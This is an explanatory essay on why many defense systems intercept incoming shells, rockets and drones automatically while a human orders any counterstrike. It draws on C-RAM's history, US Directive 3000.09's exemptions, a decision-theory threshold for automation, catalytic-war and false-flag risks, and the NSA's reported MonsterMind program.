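# Automatic interception and human-ordered counterstrikes

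## From an incoming shot to a possible reply

Many air and missile defenses can destroy an incoming shell, missile or drone without a human order for each shot, but a person usually decides separately whether to hit back at whoever fired. *Interception* means destroying or disabling a munition or drone already on its way to the defended place. A *counterstrike* is a strike on the launcher, its crew, its controllers or the territory from which the attack came. *Counterfire* is a counterstrike that uses artillery or rockets against the enemy weapons that are firing. US policy exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from review by top Pentagon officials. The exemption mainly covers interception, but the policy does not forbid an automated counterstrike.

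### One mortar attack on a base

Defending a base against mortar fire is a simple example that can involve both automatic interception and a human-ordered counterstrike. In 2005 the US military began fielding a system in Iraq called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). It links radars, alarms, a gun and command computers, most of which were already in service for other purposes. Suppose a mortar crew fires one shell at a base with C-RAM from three or four kilometers away.

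A radar detects the shell in flight and measures its position repeatedly. Software joins the measurements into a track and classifies the object, in this case as a mortar shell. It then extends the track forward to predict the point of impact and backward to calculate the launch position, called the *point of origin*. Maymí and Manz (2006), in *Ancile*, described how the Army's Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar did all this and broadcast both points in a warning message without human intervention. The process took seconds, so the warning went out while the shell was still in the air.

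On the base, loudspeakers play a recorded message and people run for cover. Maymí and Manz wanted to extend the warning to soldiers on patrol, and built a pager that compares its location with the predicted impact point. They tested it during live mortar fire in Arizona in April 2005, with one pager set to coordinates in a northern impact area and another to coordinates in a southern one. The shells set off the right pager in all cases but one.

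People were often part of the warning as well. DVIDS (2009), a US military news service, described a rocket attack during a night shift worked by Private Dustin Clark, a C-RAM operator. The system alerted him, he acquired and tracked the projectiles within seconds, and he sounded the general alarm himself.

If the base has a gun, interception comes next. C-RAM uses the land-based Phalanx, a six-barrel 20 mm weapon developed by the Navy. According to the U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, a human operator certifies the target, and the gun fires hundreds of rounds at the shell after the alarm sounds. The system can also hold fire by itself. Rider (2008), in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*, quotes the program's director, Michael Van Rassen, as saying that C-RAM automatically aborted some engagements because its rounds might have endangered friendly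 aircraft.

A base can have a warning system without being able to intercept incoming fire. A Pentagon test report for fiscal year 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, reports that seven bases in Iraq had the warning equipment and only one of them had the gun. By the spring of 2008, according to Rider's figures, C-RAM had given more than 1,500 local warnings and made 100 interceptions.

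The mortar crew remains, and may be packing up or loading another shell. The same test report describes the point of origin as information for the base commander, who determines "the best lethal or non-lethal response". The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, a handbook entry from 2012, lists a radar for sensing, loudspeakers for warning and the Phalanx for interception, but no dedicated weapon for the response, only a connection to the command systems that Army and joint forces already use. Van Rassen credited the system's data with helping soldiers "kill or capture" attackers, which can mean sending a patrol instead of firing a shell.

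### One track, two points

The arithmetic behind the track shows how closely the two points belong together. Say the radar catches the shell 1,000 meters up, still climbing at 50 meters per second and moving toward the base at 120 meters per second. Over flat ground, and leaving out air resistance, its height in meters after *t* seconds is

1,000 + 50*t* − 4.905*t*²

The shell is on the ground when this equals zero, which happens at *t* = 20.3 and *t* = −10.1. The shell will therefore land about 20 seconds from now, 2,430 meters further along, and was fired about 10 seconds ago, 1,210 meters back. A working radar also has to allow for drag and the height of the terrain, and errors in either can shift the computed launch point. But any track good enough to predict where the shell will land can also be used to estimate where it came from. SRC's *LCMR counterfire radars*, a manufacturer's page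 for a current radar of this family, claims an accuracy of 50 meters for the point of origin at a distance of 10 kilometers.

So the sensors do not require the two responses to be separate. When the alarm goes off, the computer already has map coordinates for the mortar, and engineers could send them to a howitzer as directly as they send the track to the Phalanx. C-RAM's designers sent them to a commander instead. The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Airspace Soldiers prepare for the watch* (2015) describes air-defense cells and artillery target-acquisition platoons training together on one warning system, fed by several radars.

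### Who selects the target

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the same lack of agreement around the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons. The US military does have official definitions in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and three of them are relevant here.

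- An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose design lets an operator step in and stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

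A "specific target group" means particular targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of target, such as a model of aircraft. A gun set to fire at any shell that will land inside the fence is therefore firing at a class of targets, so it counts as autonomous however simple its software. If an operator has to certify each shell before the gun fires, as in the Army's account of C-RAM, the same gun works more like a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive provides for weapons with both modes.

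In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former deputy secretary of defense, explains that a person selects the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. Work describes a human as "in the loop" when the system performs a step and waits for a person to act before continuing, and as "on the loop" when the system can sense, decide and act alone while a person watches and can abort.

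None of the three definitions depends on whether the target is a shell in flight or the mortar that fired it. An artillery crew that fires a homing shell at a launcher an officer has selected is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the shell steers itself for the last kilometer. A machine that chose the launcher and fired would be autonomous in the same sense as an automatic Phalanx. The directive distinguishes incoming munitions from other targets separately, in its exemption from senior review.

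The directive's wording may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. Targeting doctrine, which governs how US forces decide what to fire at, is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision the Pentagon approved in April. It contrasts present "human in the loop" systems, where a person initiates the action, with future ones where AI initiates it and people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

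### How long the defender has

Soldiers under mortar or rocket fire have "a few seconds to well over a minute" between the alarm and the explosion, depending on the ammunition and its trajectory, according to Maymí and Manz, who worked on the problem. In DVIDS's *C-RAM system protects deployed service members*, a soldier from a C-RAM unit gives the time to get into a bunker as 10 seconds.

Basic physics gives rough warning times for other threats. If one ignores air resistance and the powered part of the flight, a projectile fired at an angle θ over a distance *R* stays in the air for √(2*R* tan θ / *g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. This formula does not apply to a sea-skimming missile, which stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. Its warning time is the distance to the radar horizon divided by its speed. The values below are calculated from assumed shots,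 not measured.

| Threat | Assumed shot | Time to impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortar shell | 5 km away, fired at 60° | about 42 seconds from firing |
| Rocket | 5 km away, fired at 20° | about 19 seconds from firing |
| Sea-skimming missile | 5 m above the water at 300 m/s, ship's radar 20 m up | about 90 seconds from crossing the horizon |
| Ballistic missile | 300 km away, fired at 45° | about 4 minutes from launch |

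The defender has less time than this, because the radar needs some of it to build a track and the interceptor has to reach its target some way short of the defended place. At three times the assumed speed, the sea-skimming missile leaves about 30 seconds. A defense that can reach the ballistic missile only over the last 50 kilometers of its path has about half a minute of the four minutes, because the missile comes down at roughly 1.7 kilometers per second.

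A person can sometimes approve each shot in that time. The Army's account of an operator certifying C-RAM's targets is evidence that this can work against a stray shell or two, but it stops working when many arrive together. If six shells arrived within the 20 seconds of the worked example, an operator would have about three seconds for each, before subtracting any time for the radar or the gun. An attack with more munitions than operators or the defense can handle one by one is a *saturation attack*, and Work explains that large air defense systems have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. The decision about firing back doesn't have to be made before the shell lands, which is a large part of the case for treating it differently.

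Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, see the same shortage of time as a threat to human control. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defense systems and studied failures in which such systems brought down civilian and friendly military aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision, at speeds and levels of complexity that leave no room for deliberation, and that human control became meaningless in some situations. This does not make per-shot approval any more practical against a salvo, but the right to intervene in a "supervised" system is worth little to an operator who cannot tell within a few seconds whether to use it.

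Automatic air defense grew out of this problem over about eighty years. Researchers trace American systems to the intense kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, which pushed the military to automate parts of its air defense, and to the later fear of atomic air attack. SAGE, a computer network that directed continental air defense from the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defenses could reach each target. The operators then ordered the engagement. In 1956 the Navy began work on a smaller version for task forces at sea. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis followed in the 1980s. Both have modes in which the system can select and engage targets by itself while operators watch and can take back control. The land-based Phalanx reached Iraq in May 2005, and C-RAM made its first interception, of a mortar shell, in March 2006. Bode and Watts count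 at least 89 militaries with air defense systems.

The resulting design principle lets a machine engage whatever is already in flight toward the defended place, under the supervision of a person who can stop it. A person receives the point of origin, and nobody fires on it until that person gives the order.

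## Why interception and counterstrike are treated differently

The argument for letting a machine stop the shell while an officer decides about the mortar has four premises.

- An interception has to happen within seconds, while a reply can usually wait.
- A mistaken interception usually costs an interceptor, while a mistaken counterstrike kills people and may start a war.
- A munition on its way to a base is plainly a threat, while a launch position does not show who ordered the launch.
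- An enemy or a third party can exploit a reply that it knows to be automatic.

All four fit a single mortar shell fired at a base. None of them holds everywhere, and critics build their objections on the exceptions.

### Seconds for the shell, minutes for the launcher

A gun can only stop a rocket during its flight, which may last less than 20 seconds. A howitzer shell fired back at the launcher cannot change where the rocket lands, so delaying the counterstrike does not increase the damage from that rocket.

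While the officer decides, though, the launcher's crew may drive away, or reload and fire again. This is a good argument against slow approval procedures, but a weaker one for removing the approval. A launcher that escapes may turn up again the next day, or a drone or patrol may find it sooner, whereas a rocket can be intercepted only before it lands.

*Meteors, Mischief, and War*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960), makes a general version of this argument about nuclear forces. A country that would lose its bombers and missiles in a surprise attack has to launch them on the first warning, and so risks starting a war over a false alarm. A country whose weapons can survive the attack can wait for better evidence. Its enemy knows this, so it also has less reason to panic. Interception protects a base roughly as a hardened silo protects a missile. If the gun automatically stops most of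 the shells, it is less dangerous to wait for a human to order a counterstrike, and the officer can take ten minutes to find out who fired.

A defender who only intercepts will eventually lose to an attacker with more rockets than the defender has interceptors, so someone has to attack the launchers. In a long bombardment, a human commander can watch the stock of interceptors fall over hours or days and order a strike well before it runs out. A saturation attack is harder because it could exhaust the stock in a few minutes, and every minute spent on the decision may let more munitions through.

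### The price of a mistake

If the software mistakes a bird for a mortar shell, the gun wastes some ammunition, though the rounds still have to land somewhere. C-RAM automatically holds fire near friendly aircraft because an interceptor can kill people too. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note that US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq War in 2003. When the target might be a crewed aircraft, a mistaken interception can do the same kind of harm as a mistaken counterstrike.

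A counterstrike can hit the wrong place, or hit the intended place and harm people who had nothing to do with the attack. The harm can also keep growing after the strike, because the people it hits choose their own reply. The Forge, an Australian defence journal, describes a case from February 2018. Israeli air defenses destroyed an armed Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, with very little loss to Israel. Israeli leaders then ordered a strike on the airbase that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the strike, Israel attacked Syrian air defenses and positions near Damascus, and the exchange went on until Russia intervened. People ordered the Israeli strikes, so the case isn't evidence against automation in particular, but it shows that a counterstrike can lead to much greater losses than an interception.

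Automating the reply on both sides would also remove the pauses between strikes. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green borrow the term *tight coupling* from the study of industrial accidents, where it means that one action directly causes the next, with little time, visibility or opportunity for a person to step in. Two batteries, each programmed to fire at any point of origin across the border, would be tightly coupled even without advanced AI. After one shell, each side's fire would give the other side's radar a new target, and the exchange could continue until a battery was destroyed, ran out of ammunition or lost its radar.

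*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to whole countries: if several combatants have policies of automatic retaliation, a false alarm could grow into full-scale war before people intervene. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version involving millions of border drones. One violation sets off an automated response that crosses a deeper boundary, which sets off a larger response, until the war has killed almost everyone. The scenario does not estimate how likely such a war is. Like the example of the two batteries, it depends on one side's response triggering the other's.

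SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that the risk of miscalculation in a nuclear crisis may rise if decision-support software and automated capabilities push leaders to react faster. This can happen even when a person gives every order, so requiring human orders only helps if the person has some time to decide.

### Whose launcher was it?

If a shell is going to land inside the fence, stopping it is right no matter who fired it, so the gun's software does not need to determine whether the shooter was an enemy battery, a deserter or a smuggler.

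For a counterstrike, it matters a great deal who fired. Soldiers may have fired from the launch site under their government's orders or against them. An armed group that the government cannot control may have used the site briefly, or a foreign team may have left a rocket there on a timer and gone home. The radar could produce the same accurate coordinates in every case.

Herman Kahn (1960), an American nuclear strategist, gives a stranger example in *The Arms Race and Its Hazards*. Suppose a US submarine accidentally launches missiles at the United States, and its commander warns Washington before they land. Washington knows the launch was an accident, but it could still cause a war. Soviet observers might see the explosions without knowing where the missiles came from, and decide it was too dangerous to wait while the Americans worked out whom to blame. Even if the Soviets knew nothing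 about the explosions, Washington could not be sure of that and might feel pressure to strike first.

How much a launch position reveals about the attacker depends on the weapon. A large ballistic missile rising from a base deep inside a country almost certainly belongs to that country's armed forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics among the reasons a nuclear attacker could not expect to get away with it. The same paper warns that AI might lead to weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. Mortars, truck-launched rockets and small drones fall in between. Radar may locate the launcher to within tens of meters, but many people could have fired from there.

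### Catalytic war

Someone who understands how an automated response is triggered can exploit it. A *catalytic provocation* is an act by a third party meant to make two others fight, for instance by setting off one side's automated response. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction between other substances without being changed itself.

Cold War strategists worried about catalytic war, which Kahn described as a third party deliberately starting a war between the two major powers for its own reasons. In the usual version, a country ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn did not find this very plausible, because the country triggering the war would run an enormous risk. His more important reason was that he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to put in "slow reacting systems with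 a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. He wrote that a third party that tried hard enough might still succeed, but it would have a much harder time than people imagined.

Kahn took another kind of catalytic war more seriously, one in which a desperate country has a problem that only a bigger war can solve. His example was India losing a war with China and trying to get the United States to strike China and Russia. He also suggested widening the term to cover any use of military or diplomatic power to pull larger countries into a conflict. By that definition, the First World War was a catalytic war set off by Serbia and Austria. Russia's defensive mobilization triggered Germany's, because the side that mobilized first was likely to win. Kahn compared this to a badly designed, quick-reacting force that an opponent's defensive moves could set off.

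Schelling, writing in the same year, considered the problem from the position of the country being provoked. He argued that decisions, rather than accidents or mischief, cause wars, so a country can protect itself by reducing the pressure on the decision. He wanted forces secure enough that their commanders could take a few minutes to check the source of a suspicious event. He also wanted Washington and Moscow to have ways to tell each other about an accident and ask the other side not to act. By 1962 the idea had its own literature, including Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

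The slow systems that Kahn and Schelling recommended may frighten an enemy less than a reply that is certain. Kahn discussed this problem through the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wants to win does best to commit irrevocably to going straight and to make sure the other driver knows it. An automatic counterstrike is a commitment of this kind. Schelling accepted part of the objection. He agreed that if a country looks able to respond with care and restraint, an enemy thinking of starting a war may expect to lose less in it. He called this a valid argument, though not necessarily a conclusive one.

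One weakness of the objection is that automatic retaliation deters only the people it would hit. If country A automatically shells any place in country B that fires on it, B's army has a strong reason not to fire. But a third party that wants A to shell B has a strong reason to fire on A from B's territory, and the more certain A's reply is, the stronger that reason becomes. Kahn saw a different weakness. In a game of chicken, both drivers can commit to going straight, and then they crash. A government can also make retaliation fairly certain without making it instant, by promising to hit whoever was responsible once it knows who that was. This promise is somewhat less believable than automatic retaliation because leaders can lose their nerve, which is a real disadvantage of leaving the decision to a person.

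The political scientist James Johnson revived the old concept of catalytic nuclear war for an age of AI. His *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) argues that provoking a nuclear war between others is becoming more accessible to a hostile group than acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a "dirty bomb". The group needs only to corrupt the information that nuclear powers rely on. His summary for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, offers several fictional scenarios. In one, a group carries out cyber operations against two rival states and makes each attack look like the other state's work. Johnson calls this a "double-sided catalytic attack" when the group targets both at once. In another, hackers plant a faked video in one country's intelligence systems that shows its rival's generals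 planning a first strike.

There is little evidence so far that this could happen. Johnson notes that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. His real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defense ministry exposed the report as fiction, and the exchange ended there. The minister responded only with a tweet, and both governments had time to find out the truth.

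### A false-flag rocket

A smaller, more ordinary case shows the difference a human order makes. Suppose an armed group wants two neighboring countries, A and B, to fight. At night it sets up a rocket on a timer beside the wall of one of B's army posts, five kilometers from a base in A, and leaves. When the rocket flies toward the base, A's radar tracks it within a few seconds, the gun destroys it, and the computer correctly locates the launch point next to B's post. The interception was correct, even though the attack was staged to look like B's.

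Suppose A has programmed a howitzer at the base to fire at any point of origin inside B, and it fires 10 seconds after the rocket is launched. At an angle of 45 degrees, its shells take about 32 seconds to cover five kilometers, ignoring air resistance, so they land among B's soldiers 42 seconds after the launch. If B has the same kind of system and it also needs 10 seconds, B's howitzer fires at A's howitzer 20 seconds after the launch, and its shells land at 52 seconds. After a single rocket from the armed group, both armies have taken casualties from each other in less than a minute, without anyone in either army deciding to fire.

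When a human orders the counterstrike, an officer in A gets the same coordinates but has some reasons to doubt that B's soldiers fired. There was only one rocket, and it came from a place where a counterstrike was sure to hurt them. The officer can send a drone to look at the site, ask whether anyone picked up radio traffic before the launch, and telephone B. After ten minutes the drone may find an empty launching frame and a timer. If B's soldiers really were responsible, the delay gave them time to fire again or hide the launcher.

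A better-prepared group might fool the officer too. It could use a rocket from B's own stocks, wait for a week of border clashes, and release a faked video in which one of B's commanders claims the attack. The officer might then order the same strike that the machine would have carried out. This objection is serious, and most of Johnson's scenarios support it because they involve deceiving leaders and their advisers. He adds that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about their rivals and are less likely to check carefully who was behind an attack.

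Still, the group's job is harder against the officer than against the automatic howitzer. To trigger the howitzer, it only needed to know that A's software replies to a launch from inside B, and it could test this first with a cheap rocket fired from an empty field. To persuade the officer, it has to forge several kinds of evidence without knowing which ones the officer will check or how much will be enough. B also gets time to deny responsibility and show its own evidence. Johnson mentions similar ways out of one of his scenarios: counter-AI systems might expose the false information before it does severe damage, or the accused country might reassure its rival through a private channel, though such diplomacy takes longer than 42 seconds.

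The officer's advantage disappears if the officer trusts the machine without checking it. In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, people made the final decision to fire, but Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green report that operators trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Researchers call this *automation bias*. Software can also take over much of a decision without taking the last step. A review published by the Arms Control Association quotes Johnson as describing delegation to machines as "a continuum", running from human judgment to full machine autonomy at each stage of an attack. An officer who sees only a red dot marked "hostile launcher" and a button is far along that continuum toward machine autonomy.

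### A rule for when to automate

A short piece of decision theory brings the four premises together. Let *p* be the chance that the trigger is false or misattributed. Let *C* be the cost of acting wrongly, and *L* the cost of delay when the threat is real. Acting automatically has an expected cost of *pC*, because it does harm only when the trigger is wrong. Waiting for a person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, if the person catches every false trigger. Automation is the cheaper choice when *pC* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

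*p* < *L* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the highest error rate at which automation still makes sense. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units, and only their ratios matter.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly (*C*) | Cost of delay (*L*) | Automate if *p* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interception of a shell or rocket | 1 | 100 | about 99% |
| Interception that may hit a crewed aircraft | 1,000 | 100 | about 9% |
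| Counterstrike on a launch position | 1,000 | 10 | about 1% |

With these values, a machine should shoot at nearly anything that might be an incoming shell, even if most of its targets are harmless. It should fire back at a launch position only if it is right about 99 times in 100, including about who was responsible. The threshold for firing at a possible crewed aircraft is between these two, but much closer to the one for a counterstrike. The threshold therefore depends more on what a mistake would destroy than on the direction of the shot.

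The objections about launchers and ammunition change the numbers but not the rule. If a launcher is certain to keep killing people until someone destroys it, the harm from delaying the counterstrike might be 100 instead of 10, which raises the threshold to 9%. If interceptors are so scarce that each wasted one lets a real shell through later, the harm from a mistaken interception is 100 instead of 1. The threshold then falls from 99% to 50%, and the gun should fire only if a track is more likely than not to be a real threat.

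*C* also includes the risk of war. If one mistaken counterstrike in a thousand started a war, and the war did a million units of harm, that risk alone would account for the 1,000 in the table. A higher estimate of either the probability or the harm would lower the threshold further.

Provocation makes *p* the least reliable number. Suppose A has recorded 200 launches from B's side of the border, and B's army was responsible for all but one. The error rate is 0.5%, below the 1% threshold, so A automates its counterstrike. An armed group hears about it and stages four launches. Now 5 of 204 launches are false triggers, the rate is about 2.5%, and the policy is no longer sensible. The group will also choose a moment when the two countries are close to war, so a mistake becomes more harmful as well as more likely. A may not notice the change, because it will record every successful false flag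 as an attack by B.

Interception is much less vulnerable to this. A rocket fired to frame B will still hit the base, so it is a valid target and shooting it down doesn't add to the error rate. An enemy can send decoys to waste ammunition, but at the ordinary values it would have to make 99 of every 100 tracks false before the automatic gun became a bad idea.

The formula can also account for the objection that people can be fooled. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *d* of false triggers and orders a strike on the rest, the threshold becomes *L* / (*dC* + *L*). For the counterstrike, the threshold is about 2% if the officer catches half of the false triggers, which still leaves little room for automation. It rises to about 9% if the officer catches one in ten. If *d* is zero, the threshold is 100%, because a person who approves everything adds only delay. The case for human-ordered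 counterstrikes therefore depends on giving the officer time and information that did not come from the same radar.

### MonsterMind

The closest known proposal for combining an automatic defense with an automatic counterstrike comes from computer networks. In an interview published by *Wired* in August 2014, Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret files of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, the year before, described an NSA program code-named MonsterMind. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) quotes a passage of the interview saying that the program would automate the hunt for the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* adds that the software would constantly watch internet traffic for patterns indicating known or suspected attacks.

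After detecting an attack, MonsterMind would block it, which is the network version of an interception. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) describes a system also designed to strike back at the perceived attacker without anyone specifically authorizing it. Zetter (2014), reporting for *Wired*, was more cautious, writing that the program would neutralize attacks autonomously and "could be used" to retaliate.

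Snowden objected to the retaliation because attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. Someone in China, he said, could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". The hospital's computers would technically be a genuine point of origin, like the field beside B's army post. But a false-flag rocket requires a team on the ground in another country, while attackers commonly route traffic through strangers' computers even when they only want to hide. In the rule's terms, *p* is high even when no one is trying to provoke a war.

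Public knowledge of MonsterMind depends on Snowden's account. Latin Post's *Snowden* (2014) notes that the NSA did not comment to *Wired* and that Snowden had been out of the agency for over a year, so the program might since have changed or ended. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the *Wired* report described the program as "in the works". Snowden's objection would apply to any system that answers an attack by striking the computer the attack seems to come from, whatever the details of MonsterMind.

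The need for speed justifies automation more strongly in network defense than in artillery. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, notes that seconds can separate an effective response from devastating damage. He wants international law to give a victim state some latitude in how it responds, since very strict limits would reward whoever attacks first, and he thinks autonomous software can provide the response. But he would require precautions for actions that go beyond mere defense, and he argues that spillover onto a third country's networks would be an unlawful use of force, even if it came from lawful self-defense.

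His precautions come in four groups. A state should map an adversary's networks in advance, for instance with decoy files that attract intruders and reveal their methods. It should use more than one algorithm or sensor, with some systems monitoring others. It should help repair the damage it causes, including in third countries, and regularly review how its software performs. Mapping and cross-checking can lower the chance of acting on a false trigger, and repairs can reduce the resulting harm. The precautions help least against the deception that worried Snowden. Several sensors can all correctly trace an attack to a hospital's computer without detecting who took control of it.

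## What US policy exempts from senior review

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, would not cover a program like MonsterMind because it excludes cyberspace capabilities. It covers guns, missiles, jammers and armed drones. Under the latest known version, issued in January 2023, most autonomous weapons need approval from top officials. A short list of exempt weapons, including most automatic interceptors, goes through the Pentagon's ordinary process for buying weapons instead.

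### Two approvals

Under the general rule in paragraph 1.2.c, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before it enters formal development. It needs a second approval, from the policy under secretary, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, before it goes into operational use. These two approvals make up *senior review*. A military service can't avoid the second by calling a weapon a prototype, because under the directive, a prototype in operational use counts as a fielded weapon.

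The officials check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon finishes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that it resists failures and tampering, and that testers and lawyers have examined it. If a service later makes a substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets, the weapon needs a new review.

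Paragraph 1.2.d lists the exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that intercept attacks on installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft with people in them;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

Whether a weapon qualifies for the exemption depends on how the military intends to use it, as well as on what the hardware can do. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself. In a 2023 interview, the chief executive of its US maker, Anduril, said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Used this way, the Altius is semi-autonomous. But it is exempt only if the military doesn't intend it to act autonomously in any of its modes.

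### The interception clause

Under paragraph 1.2.d.(2), an automatic gun defending a base is exempt from senior review only if it meets all of several conditions.

An exempt system has to be "operator-supervised", which means an operator must be able to stop an engagement even if the system malfunctions. The directive sets no minimum reaction time, so somebody has to judge whether, for example, two seconds is enough for an operator to intervene. An operator can cut off a burst from a Phalanx, but an automated counterstrike would often have trouble meeting this condition because nobody can call back an ordinary howitzer shell once it is fired.

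The weapon has to engage "materiel targets". *Materiel* is the military word for equipment and supplies, so the term covers an incoming shell or drone but not a soldier. It also covers mortar tubes and rocket trucks, so it would not by itself rule out a strike on a launcher. People could still be hurt, since a crewed aircraft is also equipment.

The directive's glossary does not define "local defense." The natural meaning is the defense of a particular place or vehicle against attacks on it, rather than of a whole region. Hitting a mortar just outside a base's fence might count as local defense, but hitting a missile site 300 kilometers away would not.

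The word "intercept" is the strongest textual reason to treat counterstrikes differently from interception. To be exempt, the weapon has to intercept an attempted attack, such as a shell on its way to the base. Destroying the mortar prevents the next attack. The weapon's developers might argue that destroying a truck that has fired ten of its forty rockets stops an attack partway through. The glossary doesn't define "intercept", so the text doesn't completely rule out this argument. But the argument stretches the word well beyond its ordinary meaning, and it would extend the exemption to strikes that have little in common with shooting down a rocket.

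Finally, the attack has to be "time-critical" or a saturation attack. A mortar shell that will land in 20 seconds is time-critical. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour takes six minutes to cover ten kilometers, which is usually long enough for a person to approve a shot. A hundred of these drones arriving together could be a saturation attack. The clause sets no threshold for either, in seconds or in number of munitions, so a commander who leaves a gun in automatic mode against single slow drones may be outside the exemption and have no clear way to tell.

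The clause also covers only weapons that defend an installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship or vehicle, with people on board. An automatic gun guarding an unstaffed radar station, for example, seems to need senior review even if it shoots only at incoming missiles, because the station has no personnel and isn't a vehicle or vessel.

### Rules that still apply to exempt weapons

An exempt weapon skips the two approvals by senior officials but must still meet the directive's other requirements. Its design has to let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and it has to pass realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Lawyers have to review it for consistency with the law of war, and the service has to certify that its operators are trained. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 update kept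 the existing duty of commanders and operators to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive also guards against misuse of the exemptions in two ways. Pentagon purchasing rules must require a written record of why a weapon qualifies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who lead the military's regional and functional commands, must make sure that nobody without specific approval uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions don't cover. Soldiers at a base would break this rule if, without that approval, they connected their radar to a howitzer and let the gun fire at every point of origin, even if both were already in service.

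Officials outside the service that wants an exempt weapon don't review it. This may not matter much for a gun that shoots only at mortar shells. It matters more for a borderline weapon, because someone has to decide that it is exempt before it can skip the review. A Pentagon working group can advise on that decision, but the directive requires its advice only when a service or agency asks for it.

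"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also a loose standard. Tan notes that the directive does not define it, and that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Campaigners want a requirement for "meaningful human control", and the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV says the US standard falls far short of that. A flexible standard is hard to avoid for an automatic gun when a shell is 20 seconds from impact. The officer who activates the gun and decides what it may shoot at exercises most of the human judgment before the shell appears. The same flexibility is harder to justify for a strike on a launcher when there are ten minutes to decide.

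A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, provides some evidence on how well the Pentagon oversees military AI in general. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the agency questioned officials from ten of more than 300 projects to build AI weapons and tools, one from each. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized positions.

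The survey covered a small sample of ten projects, some at an early stage, and did not focus on automatic interceptors. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way a directive is. The survey's findings are still a reason to doubt that ordinary oversight can fully replace senior review for a weapon whose exemption is open to dispute.

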